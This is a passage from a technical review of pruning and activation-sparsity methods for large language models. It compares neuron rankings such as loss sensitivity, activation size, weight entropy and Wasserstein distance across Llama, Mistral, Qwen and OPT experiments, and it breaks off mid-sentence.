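Loss sensitivity is very unevenly distributed. In the median layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the supernodes account for 58.7% of the layer's total, and their share ranges from 33.0% to 86.1% across layers. The 40.2% given earlier for this model combines the layers differently. The median share is between 50.8% and 71.7% in Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

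Most supernodes are not among the most active neurons. Cherilyn and Safaai compared the two top 1% sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The index is 5.4% in the 8B model, so about 15 of the 143 neurons in a layer's top 1% are in both sets. Two random sets of this size would share one or two. Across all neurons, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.26. Agreement is slightly higher in the 70B model, with an index of 8.4% and a correlation of 0.31.

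The two rankings agree little, yet they gave perplexities of 55.8 and 65.5 in the 8B model. When half of the neurons are removed, all that matters is whether a neuron ranks in the upper or lower half. The activation ranking puts only about a tenth of the supernodes in its top 1%, but it puts 80% of them in its upper half. A rough ranking is therefore enough to keep most of the important neurons when half of all neurons remain. It works less well when fewer remain, which fits the wider gap between the methods at 70% removal.

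The concentration develops during training. Cherilyn and Safaai measured it at ten points in the training of OLMo-2-7B, from about 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The supernodes' share of loss sensitivity rose from 18.6% to 71.7%. Their overlap with the final supernodes was 0.5% at the earliest point, equal to the level expected by chance, and 46.7% at the last measurement before the final model. The model therefore develops much of its reliance on a small group of neurons before the membership of that group settles.

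### Removing the supernodes

To test whether supernodes matter, Cherilyn and Safaai again deleted half of the 8B model's neurons, this time including the supernodes. Perplexity rose to 811,894, compared with 17,429 when a random half was deleted. When they kept the number of deleted neurons fixed and varied the share that were supernodes, the damage increased with that share.

These experiments show that the model can't do without some of the supernodes, but they don't show that all 4,576 are critical. Removing the least active half of the neurons deletes 897 supernodes, yet the loss rises by only 0.16 nats more than when all the supernodes are kept. The neurons whose removal makes the model collapse must therefore be among the supernodes in the more active half.

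Results for other pruning scores also suggest that some supernodes matter far more than others, although perplexity tends to rise with the number removed across all the methods. OWL and SlimLLM removed almost the same number of supernodes, 1,009 and 1,005, but perplexity was 585 with OWL and 178 with SlimLLM. RIA removed only 710 and had a perplexity of 110, which was still higher than the perplexity with activation, even though activation removed 897.

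The most extreme case is FLAP, which removed 59.4% of the supernodes and left the model with a perplexity of 220,167. FLAP ranks neurons by how much their activations fluctuate, and its original version adds a constant to replace the average output of the deleted neurons. If Cherilyn and Safaai used only the FLAP score, they would have deleted neurons with large, steady outputs without replacing that output, and their result would not show how well the complete method performs.

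A few neurons that produce massive activations could explain both the collapse and the dose-response curve, since a set with more supernodes is more likely to include one of them. Cherilyn and Safaai leave open whether supernodes depend on the tokens where massive activations occur. The mean ablation described earlier doesn't settle this, because it would also erase a first-token spike. Deleting all the supernodes except the few neurons behind the massive activations would test whether the other supernodes also contribute to the collapse.

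### Two controls that could not fail

Cherilyn and Safaai's pruning method explicitly protects the supernodes before it removes the neurons with the lowest loss sensitivity. To test whether this protection matters, they protected the same number of random neurons instead. Perplexity was 55.9 ± 0.5, no different from the 55.8 with the supernodes protected. At first sight, this result weakens the claim that protecting the supernodes keeps the model working.

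The result follows from the procedure, which deletes neurons in order of increasing loss sensitivity and stops at 70% of a layer. It can therefore never reach the top 1%, protected or not. Protecting random neurons only saves a few that the procedure would otherwise have deleted. The authors similarly explain that the ranking alone puts the supernodes far above the cut.

The same reasoning applies to another control in the 70B model, where protecting the most active 1% of neurons gave the same perplexity as protecting the supernodes (10.71), even though the two sets shared only 15.4% of their neurons. Cherilyn and Safaai infer that very active neurons are an effective substitute set to protect. But both runs used the loss ranking to choose which neurons to delete, which kept the supernodes safe either way, so the result would have been about the same if the most active neurons had been irrelevant.

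A proper test of the protection would use a ranking that doesn't already spare the supernodes. For example, protecting them while deleting the neurons with the lowest Wanda scores would show how much of Wanda's perplexity of 989 comes from removing supernodes. If perplexity stayed in the hundreds, the cause would be Wanda's ranking of the other neurons.

### Sampling error and implementation

The difference between 55.8 and 65.5 is too small to establish that loss sensitivity is better than activation in the 8B model. The amount of calibration data has a larger effect. For a close variant of the loss-based method, the calibration sets gave these perplexities on WikiText-2:

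| Calibration text | Passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 32 | 79.3 |
| WikiText-2 | 64 | 55.7 |
| WikiText-2 | 128 | 48.4 |
| WikiText-2 and C4 | 128 | 49.9 |
| C4 | 128 | 40.3 |

Estimating loss sensitivity well takes a lot of computation because a few tokens with both a large activation and a large gradient can dominate the average. Collecting it also took 15 minutes on one processor, compared with 8 minutes for activations alone.

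Implementation details matter even more. In a second version of the pruning program, which omits some of the main version's later processing, removing the half of the neurons with the lowest loss sensitivity gave a perplexity of 24.9, compared with 55.8 in the main version. Only comparisons within one version are meaningful, and even those may not hold in the other. Protecting an extra group of neurons lowered perplexity from 55.8 to 42.6 in the main version but made no difference in the second.

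That extra group contains neurons whose gate and up rows read mainly from the residual stream coordinates that the previous layer's supernodes write to. Cherilyn and Safaai call such neurons a "read halo". In the second version of the program, deleting halo neurons before others slightly lowered perplexity when half of all neurons were removed, from 24.9 to 24.5. When 70% were removed, deleting halo neurons first raised perplexity from 629 to 1,221. The halo neurons seem to duplicate information that the model can get elsewhere, and to become important when too many of the other sources are gone.

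### Ranking neurons by their outgoing weights

Activation isn't the only cheap ranking that avoids some of the damage of random removal. Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, ranked neurons by how evenly their outgoing weights are spread, which requires no text at all. If $v_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to coordinate $j$ of the layer's output, they compute

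$$r_{ij} = \frac{|v_{ij}|}{\sum_k |v_{ik}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j r_{ij}\ln r_{ij}$$

The entropy $H_i$ is high if a neuron writes to all coordinates about equally and low if a few weights dominate. With four equal weights, it is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If one weight makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, it is 0.17. Stahlberg and Kumar removed the neurons with the highest entropy because they reasoned that a neuron that writes about equally to all coordinates is unlikely to have a precise function.

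Researchers deleted a quarter of the feed-forward neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The average score covers seven tests, including MMLU and the factual-knowledge test TriviaQA.

| Neurons removed (25%) | Average score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 52.0 | 60.2 |
| Highest entropy | 45.0 | 36.3 | 23.5 |
| Random | 38.8 | 26.9 | 8.4 |
| Shortest write vectors | 23.4 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

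Removing the neurons with the shortest write vectors was much worse than removing random ones. Two older methods based on the same idea did no better, averaging 23.5 and 23.1, even though one of them also adjusts other weights to compensate for each removal. Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that the usual intuition that small weights matter little fails in gated layers, and that these methods removed critical neurons.

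A neuron with a short write vector can still contribute a lot, because the activation that multiplies the vector can be large. If training had balanced the lengths of each neuron's up row and write vector, neurons with short write vectors would also tend to have small activations. The collapse suggests that at least a few important neurons break this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing which neurons to remove by weight size did slightly better than choosing at random, but the size score included the incoming weights, and both perplexities were in the thousands.

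Entropy has an advantage over activation norm and weight norm because rescaling a neuron without changing its function alters both norms but leaves every $r_{ij}$, and so the entropy, the same. The entropy ranking may also do well because it keeps neurons with a few very large outgoing weights, the kind that can create massive activations. Stahlberg and Kumar wanted a method that needs no data, so they didn't test activation, and their experiment can't show whether entropy or activation is the better guide.

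They also tried making outgoing weights less even by adding a term to the training objective. Fine-tuning with this term improved the PaLM 2 models' scores by an average of 3.45% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and it helped in five of six tests of Gemma 2 models. This is modest evidence that uneven outgoing weights are useful in themselves.

In the pruning experiment, pruning only the bottom half of the layers lowered average accuracy by 7.8 points, and pruning only the top half lowered it by 6.5. These losses sum to 14.3 points, almost the same as the 14.2 points lost when all layers were pruned. The effects of pruning the two halves therefore barely interacted, at least on these tests.

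### How many neurons to take from each layer

Even when a ranking correctly orders the neurons within each layer, pruning can fail if too many are removed from the wrong layers. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent prune Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematical model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. The agent could inspect the weights and activations and test up to 50 pruned versions. It found sets of 12.5–15% of the neurons that could be removed while lowering the score on differential equations by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard pruning that removed an equal share from every layer exceeded the allowed loss at every share the researchers tried.

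That score, BLEU, compares an answer's notation with a reference, so it can miss mathematical mistakes. Koltcov and colleagues checked the solutions separately and found that fewer were correct after the agent's largest set of neurons was removed. The model also only had to keep a narrow ability, and many of the deleted neurons may be important for other kinds of text. On a second task, classifying emotions, an automatic search without a language model did about as well as the agent, removing 15.9% of neurons compared with 14–21.4% in the agent's successful runs.

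Gradients aren't always a good basis for dividing the removals among layers. *PALS* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed individual weights, gradient-based scores gave worse divisions than random ones. Activation percentiles worked better in Llama 2 7B, lowering perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96 with half of the weights removed, but they didn't help in Mistral-7B. This doesn't contradict the good results for loss sensitivity in Llama-3.1-70B, because choosing how much to remove from each layer is a different problem from choosing which neurons to remove within a layer. Whether gradients are useful therefore has to be tested for each method.

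### The same neurons on different text

A neuron's place in an activation ranking depends on the text as well as the model. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that two samples from the same source gave nearly identical activation-based rankings of feed-forward neurons, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.62 between WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes newspaper articles. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while the ranks of others changed greatly.

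The first figure shows that a modest sample is enough to measure activity on one kind of text, but the second shows that no sample of that text alone can establish that a neuron is quiet in general. Liu and colleagues improved pruning by comparing neurons only with others that respond similarly to a change of text. When half of Llama 2 7B was removed with a Wanda-based method, this lowered the model's perplexity from 262 to 61.

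Loss sensitivity is less stable across different kinds of text than activation. Cherilyn and Safaai identified supernodes using WikiText-2, C4, computer code and scientific papers, and the sets from different sources had an average Jaccard overlap of about 6%. The overlap for the most active neurons was 3.7 times as high, or roughly 22%. They recommend calibrating on the kind of text that the pruned model will handle. Their results don't fully support this, since calibrating on C4 gave a lower WikiText-2 perplexity than calibrating on WikiText-2. The broader range of text in C4 may matter more than a close match.

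The calibration text can also determine which abilities survive pruning, and an average score may not show this. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the individual weights in Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how much of the intact model's score the pruned model kept on each kind of task.

| Calibration text | General | Code | Maths |
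|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Average accuracy on two commonsense tests differed by less than three percentage points across the calibration sets that Xu and colleagues compared. Those tests alone would suggest that the choice of calibration set hardly matters, even though calibrating on C4 had almost eliminated the model's ability to write code. Xu and colleagues removed weights rather than neurons, and the effect was several times smaller with Wanda than with SparseGPT. But the warning also applies to any ranking based on activations, because a neuron that mainly handles code is unlikely to be active on text without code.

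### Quiet on one task, active on another

Pochinkov and Schoots deliberately used such differences to remove coding ability. They scored each neuron by dividing its mean absolute activation on code by its mean absolute activation on general text. A neuron that averages 0.4 on code and 0.02 on general text scores 20. It would look like one of the least useful neurons in a ranking based on general text alone, but here it is among the first removed because it is so much more active on code.

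Removing the highest-scoring feed-forward neurons from OPT-6.7B had increased perplexity on code 64-fold by the time perplexity on general text had doubled. Loss had risen by 4.2 nats on code and 0.7 on general text. So neurons that contribute little to predicting one kind of text can be essential for another. The separation wasn't complete, and it was weaker between Python and other programming languages than between code and general text.

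The abilities separate more neatly in some models than in others. The largest gap between the two drops in accuracy was 59.6 percentage points in OPT-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that the gap is larger in OPT because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, while Pythia was not. They had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant and so reduce the separation. Comparing two differently trained model families isn't enough to establish dropout's effect.

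Deleting neurons by this ratio can also break the model, because a neuron with a ratio only slightly above 1 can still have a huge activation on all text. In Llama 2 7B, Pochinkov and Schoots used the method to reduce toxic comments. Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons worked well, raising perplexity only from 7.90 to 7.94. After a second round of the same size, perplexity passed 100,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to zero. They suspected that they had deleted "critical neurons" whose large activations affect normalisation, which is what later work on massive activations would predict.

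Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from both ends of a similar ranking. They studied Qwen2.5 models specialised in maths or code. They scored each neuron by subtracting its mean absolute activation on ordinary questions and conversations from its mean absolute activation on the target task, then dividing by its standard deviation over all prompts. They deleted an equal share of neurons from every layer, starting with those least specific to the target task.

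| Neurons removed | 7B maths model | 1.5B maths model | 7B code model | 1.5B code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |

Random removal did more damage in every model, with two random draws at each level. When the researchers instead deleted the neurons most specific to the task, accuracy collapsed completely at about 10% removal. Siam and colleagues describe these as the most active neurons, but the score measures the difference in a neuron's average activation between tasks. A neuron with average activations of 0.5 and 0.8 on the two kinds of text has the same difference as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on the target task.

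Part of the lost accuracy also came from the models failing to stop generating text. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B maths model ended 99.7% of its answers in an endless loop, but it still got 68.7% of the problems right because it often gave the correct answer before looping. A short period of retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 35% of the neurons removed, retraining raised accuracy from 57.9% to 73.8% in the 7B maths model and from 43.3% to 68.3% in the 7B code model.

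On ordinary questions and conversations, deleting the neurons most specific to maths or code changed the models' answers relatively little, so the collapse on the target task wasn't a general breakdown like the one that follows the loss of a massive activation. Deleting the least specific neurons changed those answers more than deleting either the most specific neurons or random ones.

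## Silent neurons and skipping small activations token by token

A neuron can look inactive because it never fires on any text tested, fires only on rare tokens, or has a small activation on the current token. Deleting a neuron that never fires does not affect predictions on the tested text, but deleting one that detects a rare word harms predictions wherever that word appears. A neuron that is nearly silent on the current token may be among the most active on the next.

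### Neurons that never fire

Voita and colleagues looked for silent neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These older models use ReLU, so a silent neuron outputs exactly zero. The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, code, legal text, medical abstracts and other material. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired, and the researchers call these neurons "dead".

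The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns such as particular words, which are few enough that many can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons, so few concepts can have their own.

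Deleting any number of dead neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, because each one's term in the layer's sum, $a_i v_i$, is zero on every token. Deleting many neurons with small activations can do serious damage, because their individually tiny effects can add up.

But this guarantee covers only the text tested. A neuron that fires on one token in ten million has about a 14% chance of staying silent through 20 million tokens, assuming its firings are independent. It would fire about 100 times in a billion. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

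### Rare detectors and average perplexity

Many of the live neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens caused at least 95% of its firings and it fired at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't.

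More than 80% of the detectors have write vectors that point away from the token they detect. These detectors promote likely next tokens while removing the current token's identity from the residual stream, so deleting one would leave that information in place.

A detector that fires this rarely has a low activation norm. If it outputs 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its root mean square activation is 0.05, half that of a neuron that outputs 0.1 on every token.

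Average perplexity can also hide the damage from deleting such neurons. Suppose an experimenter deletes a group of detectors, which raises the loss by 4 nats on 1% of tokens and changes nothing elsewhere:

| Tokens | Share | Loss before | Loss after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| Rare | 1% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 54.6 | 2,981 |
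| All | 100% | 1.822 | 1.862 | 6.18 | 6.44 |

The model now gives the correct rare tokens about one fifty-fifth of their former probability, but overall perplexity rises by only 4%, which by itself would look like an excellent pruning result.

Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring the loss on rare tokens separately. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) did so while removing neurons from the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) used a similar method and found that a small group of neurons develops a large influence on rare tokens during training, while most neurons have almost no influence on them. Some neurons in this group make rare tokens more likely, and others make them less likely. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, reports that predicting rare tokens requires neurons beyond those that suffice for common ones. These neurons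 influence rare *next* tokens, so they don't necessarily fire rarely, but average perplexity can understate their importance in the same way.

### Why newer models have few exact zeros

SiLU and GELU approach zero for strongly negative inputs but almost never reach it. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) found almost no neurons with zero output in Llama-3-8B or Phi-2 in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) report in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* that about 95% of activations in ReLU models are zero.

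Replacing SiLU with ReLU in a trained model creates exact zeros but greatly reduces the model's accuracy unless it is trained further. In *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), this change lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy on eight tests from 69.9% to 32.3%.

Most activations in a SwiGLU model are still close to zero, though. To speed up generation, threshold methods treat the smallest ones as zero, choosing which neurons to skip anew at every token. A model generating one token at a time spends most of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, and it doesn't need to move the weights of skipped neurons. Those weights stay in memory, so the model can still use them for the next token.

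### Two threshold methods from 2024

CATS chooses neurons by their gate results. Lee and colleagues ran each model on 500 samples of text and recorded the absolute values of the gate results after SiLU. To skip 70% of a layer's neurons, they set a threshold at the 70th percentile of these values. The model then computes every gate result, sets those with absolute values below the threshold to zero, and uses only the remaining neurons' up rows and write vectors. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tests without retraining.

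| Neurons skipped | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 43.7% | 47.6% |

CATS's weakness is that it ignores the up result. A neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up result of 30 has an activation of 3, while one with a gate value of 1 and an up result of 0.2 has an activation of 0.2. CATS would skip the first neuron before the second because its gate value is smaller, even though its activation is larger.

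TEAL, a method by Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, instead zeroes small entries in each matrix's input vector, including the inputs to the attention matrices. The down matrix takes the neurons' activations as input, so zeroing entries there skips neurons. The gate and up matrices take the normalised residual stream as input, so there TEAL skips coordinates of that stream rather than neurons.

TEAL sets its thresholds in advance, using activations from general text. To divide the skipping among the seven matrices of a transformer layer, it tries raising the share slightly for each matrix and keeps the change that disturbs the layer's output least. It repeats this step until it reaches the target. Perplexity on WikiText rose as follows:

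| Share skipped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.87 | 2.93 | 3.12 |
| 25% | 5.94 | 3.02 | 3.13 |
| 40% | 6.21 | 3.52 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 6.67 | 4.30 | 3.50 |
| 65% | 9.06 | 6.29 | 4.28 |

When 50% of activations are skipped, the loss of Llama 3 70B rises by 0.38 nats, three times the increase for the 8B model. But its average score on six benchmarks falls by 2.2 points, from 80.4 to 78.3, while the 8B model's falls by 4.7. The larger model therefore tolerates skipping worse by perplexity but better by accuracy.

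In these tests, TEAL skipped small activations only in the second half of each text. Skipping them at every token except the first few gave nearly the same perplexity, but including those first tokens raised it further. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues attribute this increase to attention sinks.

### How much skipping current models tolerate

In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest rule by computing every neuron's full activation, keeping the largest 30% at each token and zeroing the rest. In most of the models they tried, perplexity rose by less than 3%, which corresponds to a rise in loss of less than about 0.03 nats. This test saves no time, because the model has to compute all the activations before comparing them. The practical version of Prox uses compressed copies of the gate and up matrices to estimate which activations will be largest, then computes only those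 neurons exactly.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations each model can skip while keeping 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks. At each token, they kept the largest activations until their absolute values added up to a chosen share of the layer's total. If the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the share is 80%, the rule keeps 5 and 3 and skips the rest.

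| Model | Skippable activations, base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |

Larger models usually tolerate more skipping, though the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tolerates more than the 32-billion one. The figures depend on using the full activation. In the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the researchers could skip 28.0% when they applied the same rule to only the gate values, and 30.5% when they applied it to only the up results. Tolerance also varied between tasks, so when average accuracy falls by 1%, accuracy on one task can fall by more.

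Further training can raise these limits considerably. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using only the neurons with the largest gate values at each token. After about 30 billion tokens of training, the models could skip 75–85% of their neurons and stay within 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points of their original average accuracy.

Training also changed which measure worked best. When Yin and Li skipped 85% of the neurons in the untrained Llama-3.2-3B, choosing them by gate value gave an accuracy 9.8 points lower than choosing them by up result. After 10 billion tokens of training with each rule, choosing by gate value gave an accuracy 1.5 points higher. How well a measure picks out important neurons therefore depends partly on whether the model was trained with it.

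### Skipping by activation and gradient

Song and colleagues argue that activation size is a poor basis for skipping in newer models. Their score for each neuron adds a correction to the product of activation and gradient:

$$a_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a_i|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of the activation function, before multiplication by the up result, and $s_i$ is the gradient of the log probability of the next generated token. The sum runs over all neurons in the layer. The correction is meant to account for how switching off one neuron changes the scores of neurons in later layers.

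The intact Llama-3-8B scored 26.5 BLEU for its written answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Neurons ranked by | 10% switched off | 50% switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 29.3 | 24.5 |
| Activation size | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Absolute activation times gradient | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| Activation times gradient | 20.7 | 4.2 |

Switching off the least active 10% nearly halved the score, which is hard to reconcile with CATS, where skipping half of the neurons by a similar measure lowered accuracy by less than two points. One difference is that Song and colleagues also switched off attention heads. But in Phi-2, switching off half of the feed-forward neurons by size, and no attention heads, still cut BLEU from 33.9 to 24.1. Another difference is that in the CATS tests the model chooses between given answers, while small errors can build up when a model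 writes its own.

If all 14,336 neurons in a layer have gradients of similar size, the square root in the formula is about 120 times one gradient, so the correction is about 60 times as large as the product it corrects. The score would then be almost proportional to $|a_i|$ and would rank neurons in nearly the same order as activation size. Yet the two rankings gave very different results. Perhaps a few neurons have most of the gradient, or the baseline differed in some other way. Until someone explains the difference, the result is weak evidence that gradients are a better way to choose neurons than activation size.

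### Skipping half and deleting half

Skipping half of the activations at each token harms a model's performance far less than permanently deleting the least active half of the neurons. The closest available comparison is between TEAL and the pruning experiment by Cherilyn and Safaai, which differ in several ways.

| | Skipping with TEAL | Deleting the least active half |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
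| Test text | WikiText validation set | WikiText-2 test set |
| What goes | Half of the inputs to all matrices, including attention | Half of the feed-forward neurons |
| Choice | New at each token | One set for all text |
| Start of the text | Left intact | Affected too |
| Share per layer | Equal | Up to 70% |
| Perplexity | 5.87 to 6.67 | 6.2 to 65.5 |
| Rise in loss | 0.13 nats | 2.4 nats |

Deletion raises the loss about 18 times as much as TEAL does. The slight differences in models and test sets are unlikely to explain much of that gap. TEAL probably benefits from the intact first half and the even division among layers, but it is also at a disadvantage because it skips parts of the attention computation.

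The gap probably exists mainly because different neurons have small activations on different tokens. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each outputs 10 on a different one of four tokens and 0.1 on the other three. Skipping the two smallest activations at each token removes 0.02% of the total squared activation. Deleting any two neurons removes 50% and leaves two of the four tokens with no large activation. All four neurons have the same root mean square activation, 5.0, so ranking them by activation can't show which two to delete.

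Skipping the smallest activations at each token never removes more squared activation than permanently deleting the same number of neurons, because those same neurons could be skipped at every token. It also keeps the neurons that create massive activations on the tokens where they spike, since their activations are never small there. A small activation is therefore good evidence that the model can do without the neuron on that token, but much weaker evidence that the neuron can be removed permanently.

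### Between one token and all text

Some experiments skip the same neurons for more than one token. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues processed several texts at once and skipped the activations that were smallest on average across them. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, they could skip about 60% of the activations with one text, but only about 38% with four texts for the same error. They note that as the number of texts grows, the method turns into permanent pruning by activation size.

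GLASS, by Sattarifard and colleagues, chooses which neurons to keep once per prompt. While the full model reads the prompt, GLASS ranks the neurons in each layer by their average absolute activation. It averages this ranking with a fixed one, based on text that the model generated from an empty prompt. The model then writes its whole answer with the top half of the neurons. The researchers measured perplexity on answers that the intact model had written to 3,602 short instructions.

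| Basis for choosing half of the neurons | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.70 | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Fixed ranking only | 5.66 | 4.69 | 6.37 |
| Both | 3.40 | 4.03 | 4.49 |

The fixed ranking here uses the average of $|as|$. With it, Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of only 4.69, but this doesn't show that permanent deletion is harmless. The intact model's own answers are easier for it to predict than Wikipedia articles, and all the neurons are available while the model reads the prompt, including its first token.

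The fixed choice beats the prompt-based one in Llama 3 8B, perhaps because a short prompt gives too little evidence of which neurons matter for the answer. Sattarifard and colleagues call the fixed choice unstable because its standard deviation is 2.59, compared with 0.04 for the prompt-based choice and 0.03 for the combined one. But the two smaller figures look like standard errors, since 2.59 divided by the square root of 3,602 is about 0.04. If so, the fixed choice may be no more variable than the others.

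In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, they compared each choice with the half of the neurons that proved most active on a given text. Their overlap figures imply that the fixed choice contained about 68% of those neurons, the prompt-based choice 69% and the combined choice 75%. A random half would contain 50%.

In *SEAP*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose which neurons and attention heads to remove separately for each of five kinds of task, such as maths or code, and trained a small network to recognise which kind a prompt belongs to. They removed half of the neurons and attention heads in Llama 2 7B, ranking them by a combination of activation and weight size. Average accuracy on nine tests was 46.7% with a separate choice for each kind of task and 32.9% with one fixed choice, compared with 59.4% for the intact model. The task-specific version also removed fewer neurons from the more sensitive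 layers, while the fixed version removed an equal share from each layer, so part of the 13.8-point gain may not come from choosing separately for each kind of task.

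## Neurons whose effect their activation size does not show

Skipping rules treat a neuron as unnecessary on any token where its activation is near zero. This works for most neurons, but in some, the differences between small activations help the model with grammar. Other neurons change the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. Researchers have had to find such neurons by ranking them on something other than activation size.

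### Wasserstein neurons

When a neuron's weight row multiplies the input, the results over many tokens usually form something close to a bell curve. In a few neurons they have two humps or a lopsided tail instead. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, scored each neuron by how far its distribution is from a bell curve. They subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and compute

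$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(z) - \Phi^{-1}(z)\right| dz$$

Here $F^{-1}(z)$ is the value below which a share $z$ of the neuron's normalised results fall, and $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the corresponding value for a standard bell curve. The score, called the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell curve. A neuron with only two, equally likely results would score about 0.54. In Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050 and one of the unusual neurons scored 0.524.

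The normalisation removes size completely. Multiplying all of a neuron's results by 100 leaves the score unchanged, so the measure depends only on shape.

High-scoring neurons also tend to give different results for similar inputs. To measure this, Sawmya and colleagues take pairs of tokens and divide the difference between the neuron's two results by the difference between the two input vectors, after rescaling both. The average ratio, which they call mapping difficulty, correlates strongly with the Wasserstein distance.

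A later experiment used SparseGPT to delete weights from 3% of the neurons in every feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B. Choosing the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance did more damage than choosing those with the highest mean, the highest variance or the largest average weight, and far more than choosing at random. The model's performance collapsed once at least 95% of the chosen neurons' weights were deleted, which didn't happen with random neurons.

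This is one of the few direct comparisons with rankings based on size, but it has limits. The sizes are of matrix outputs before any nonlinearity. Ranking by highest mean also puts a neuron with large negative outputs last. The neurons include outputs of the down matrix, which are residual stream coordinates. The unusual neurons may also just be hard to compute with few weights. Leaving them intact while deleting more weights elsewhere didn't seem to help, so a neuron's fragility is not enough reason to protect it at the expense of the others.

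### What a negative input can do

Unlike ReLU, SiLU and GELU don't turn every negative input into zero. SiLU's lowest value is about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28, and its output returns towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A gated layer multiplies this small output by the up result, which can make it much larger. The table assumes an up result of 10.

| Gate result | After SiLU | Activation | Activation with a ReLU gate |
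|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 10 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2.7 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −1.4 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −0.15 | 0 |

With SiLU, the neuron's output differs between the last three inputs, whereas a ReLU gate would make them indistinguishable. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a slightly negative gate result also reverses the sign of the activation, so a neuron that usually strengthens a direction already present in the residual stream can weaken it instead.

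In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) give an example from Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU. They looked for pairs of tokens that one neuron in the second layer separates much more than expected from the similarity of the inputs. Most of the top pairs involve grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations are negative, but one is much lower than the other. GELU turns −0.5 into about −0.15 and −3 into about −0.004, for example, so the outputs still differ.

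### Removing only the negative side

To find out whether models use these values, Kong and colleagues changed only the negative pre-activations of selected neurons:

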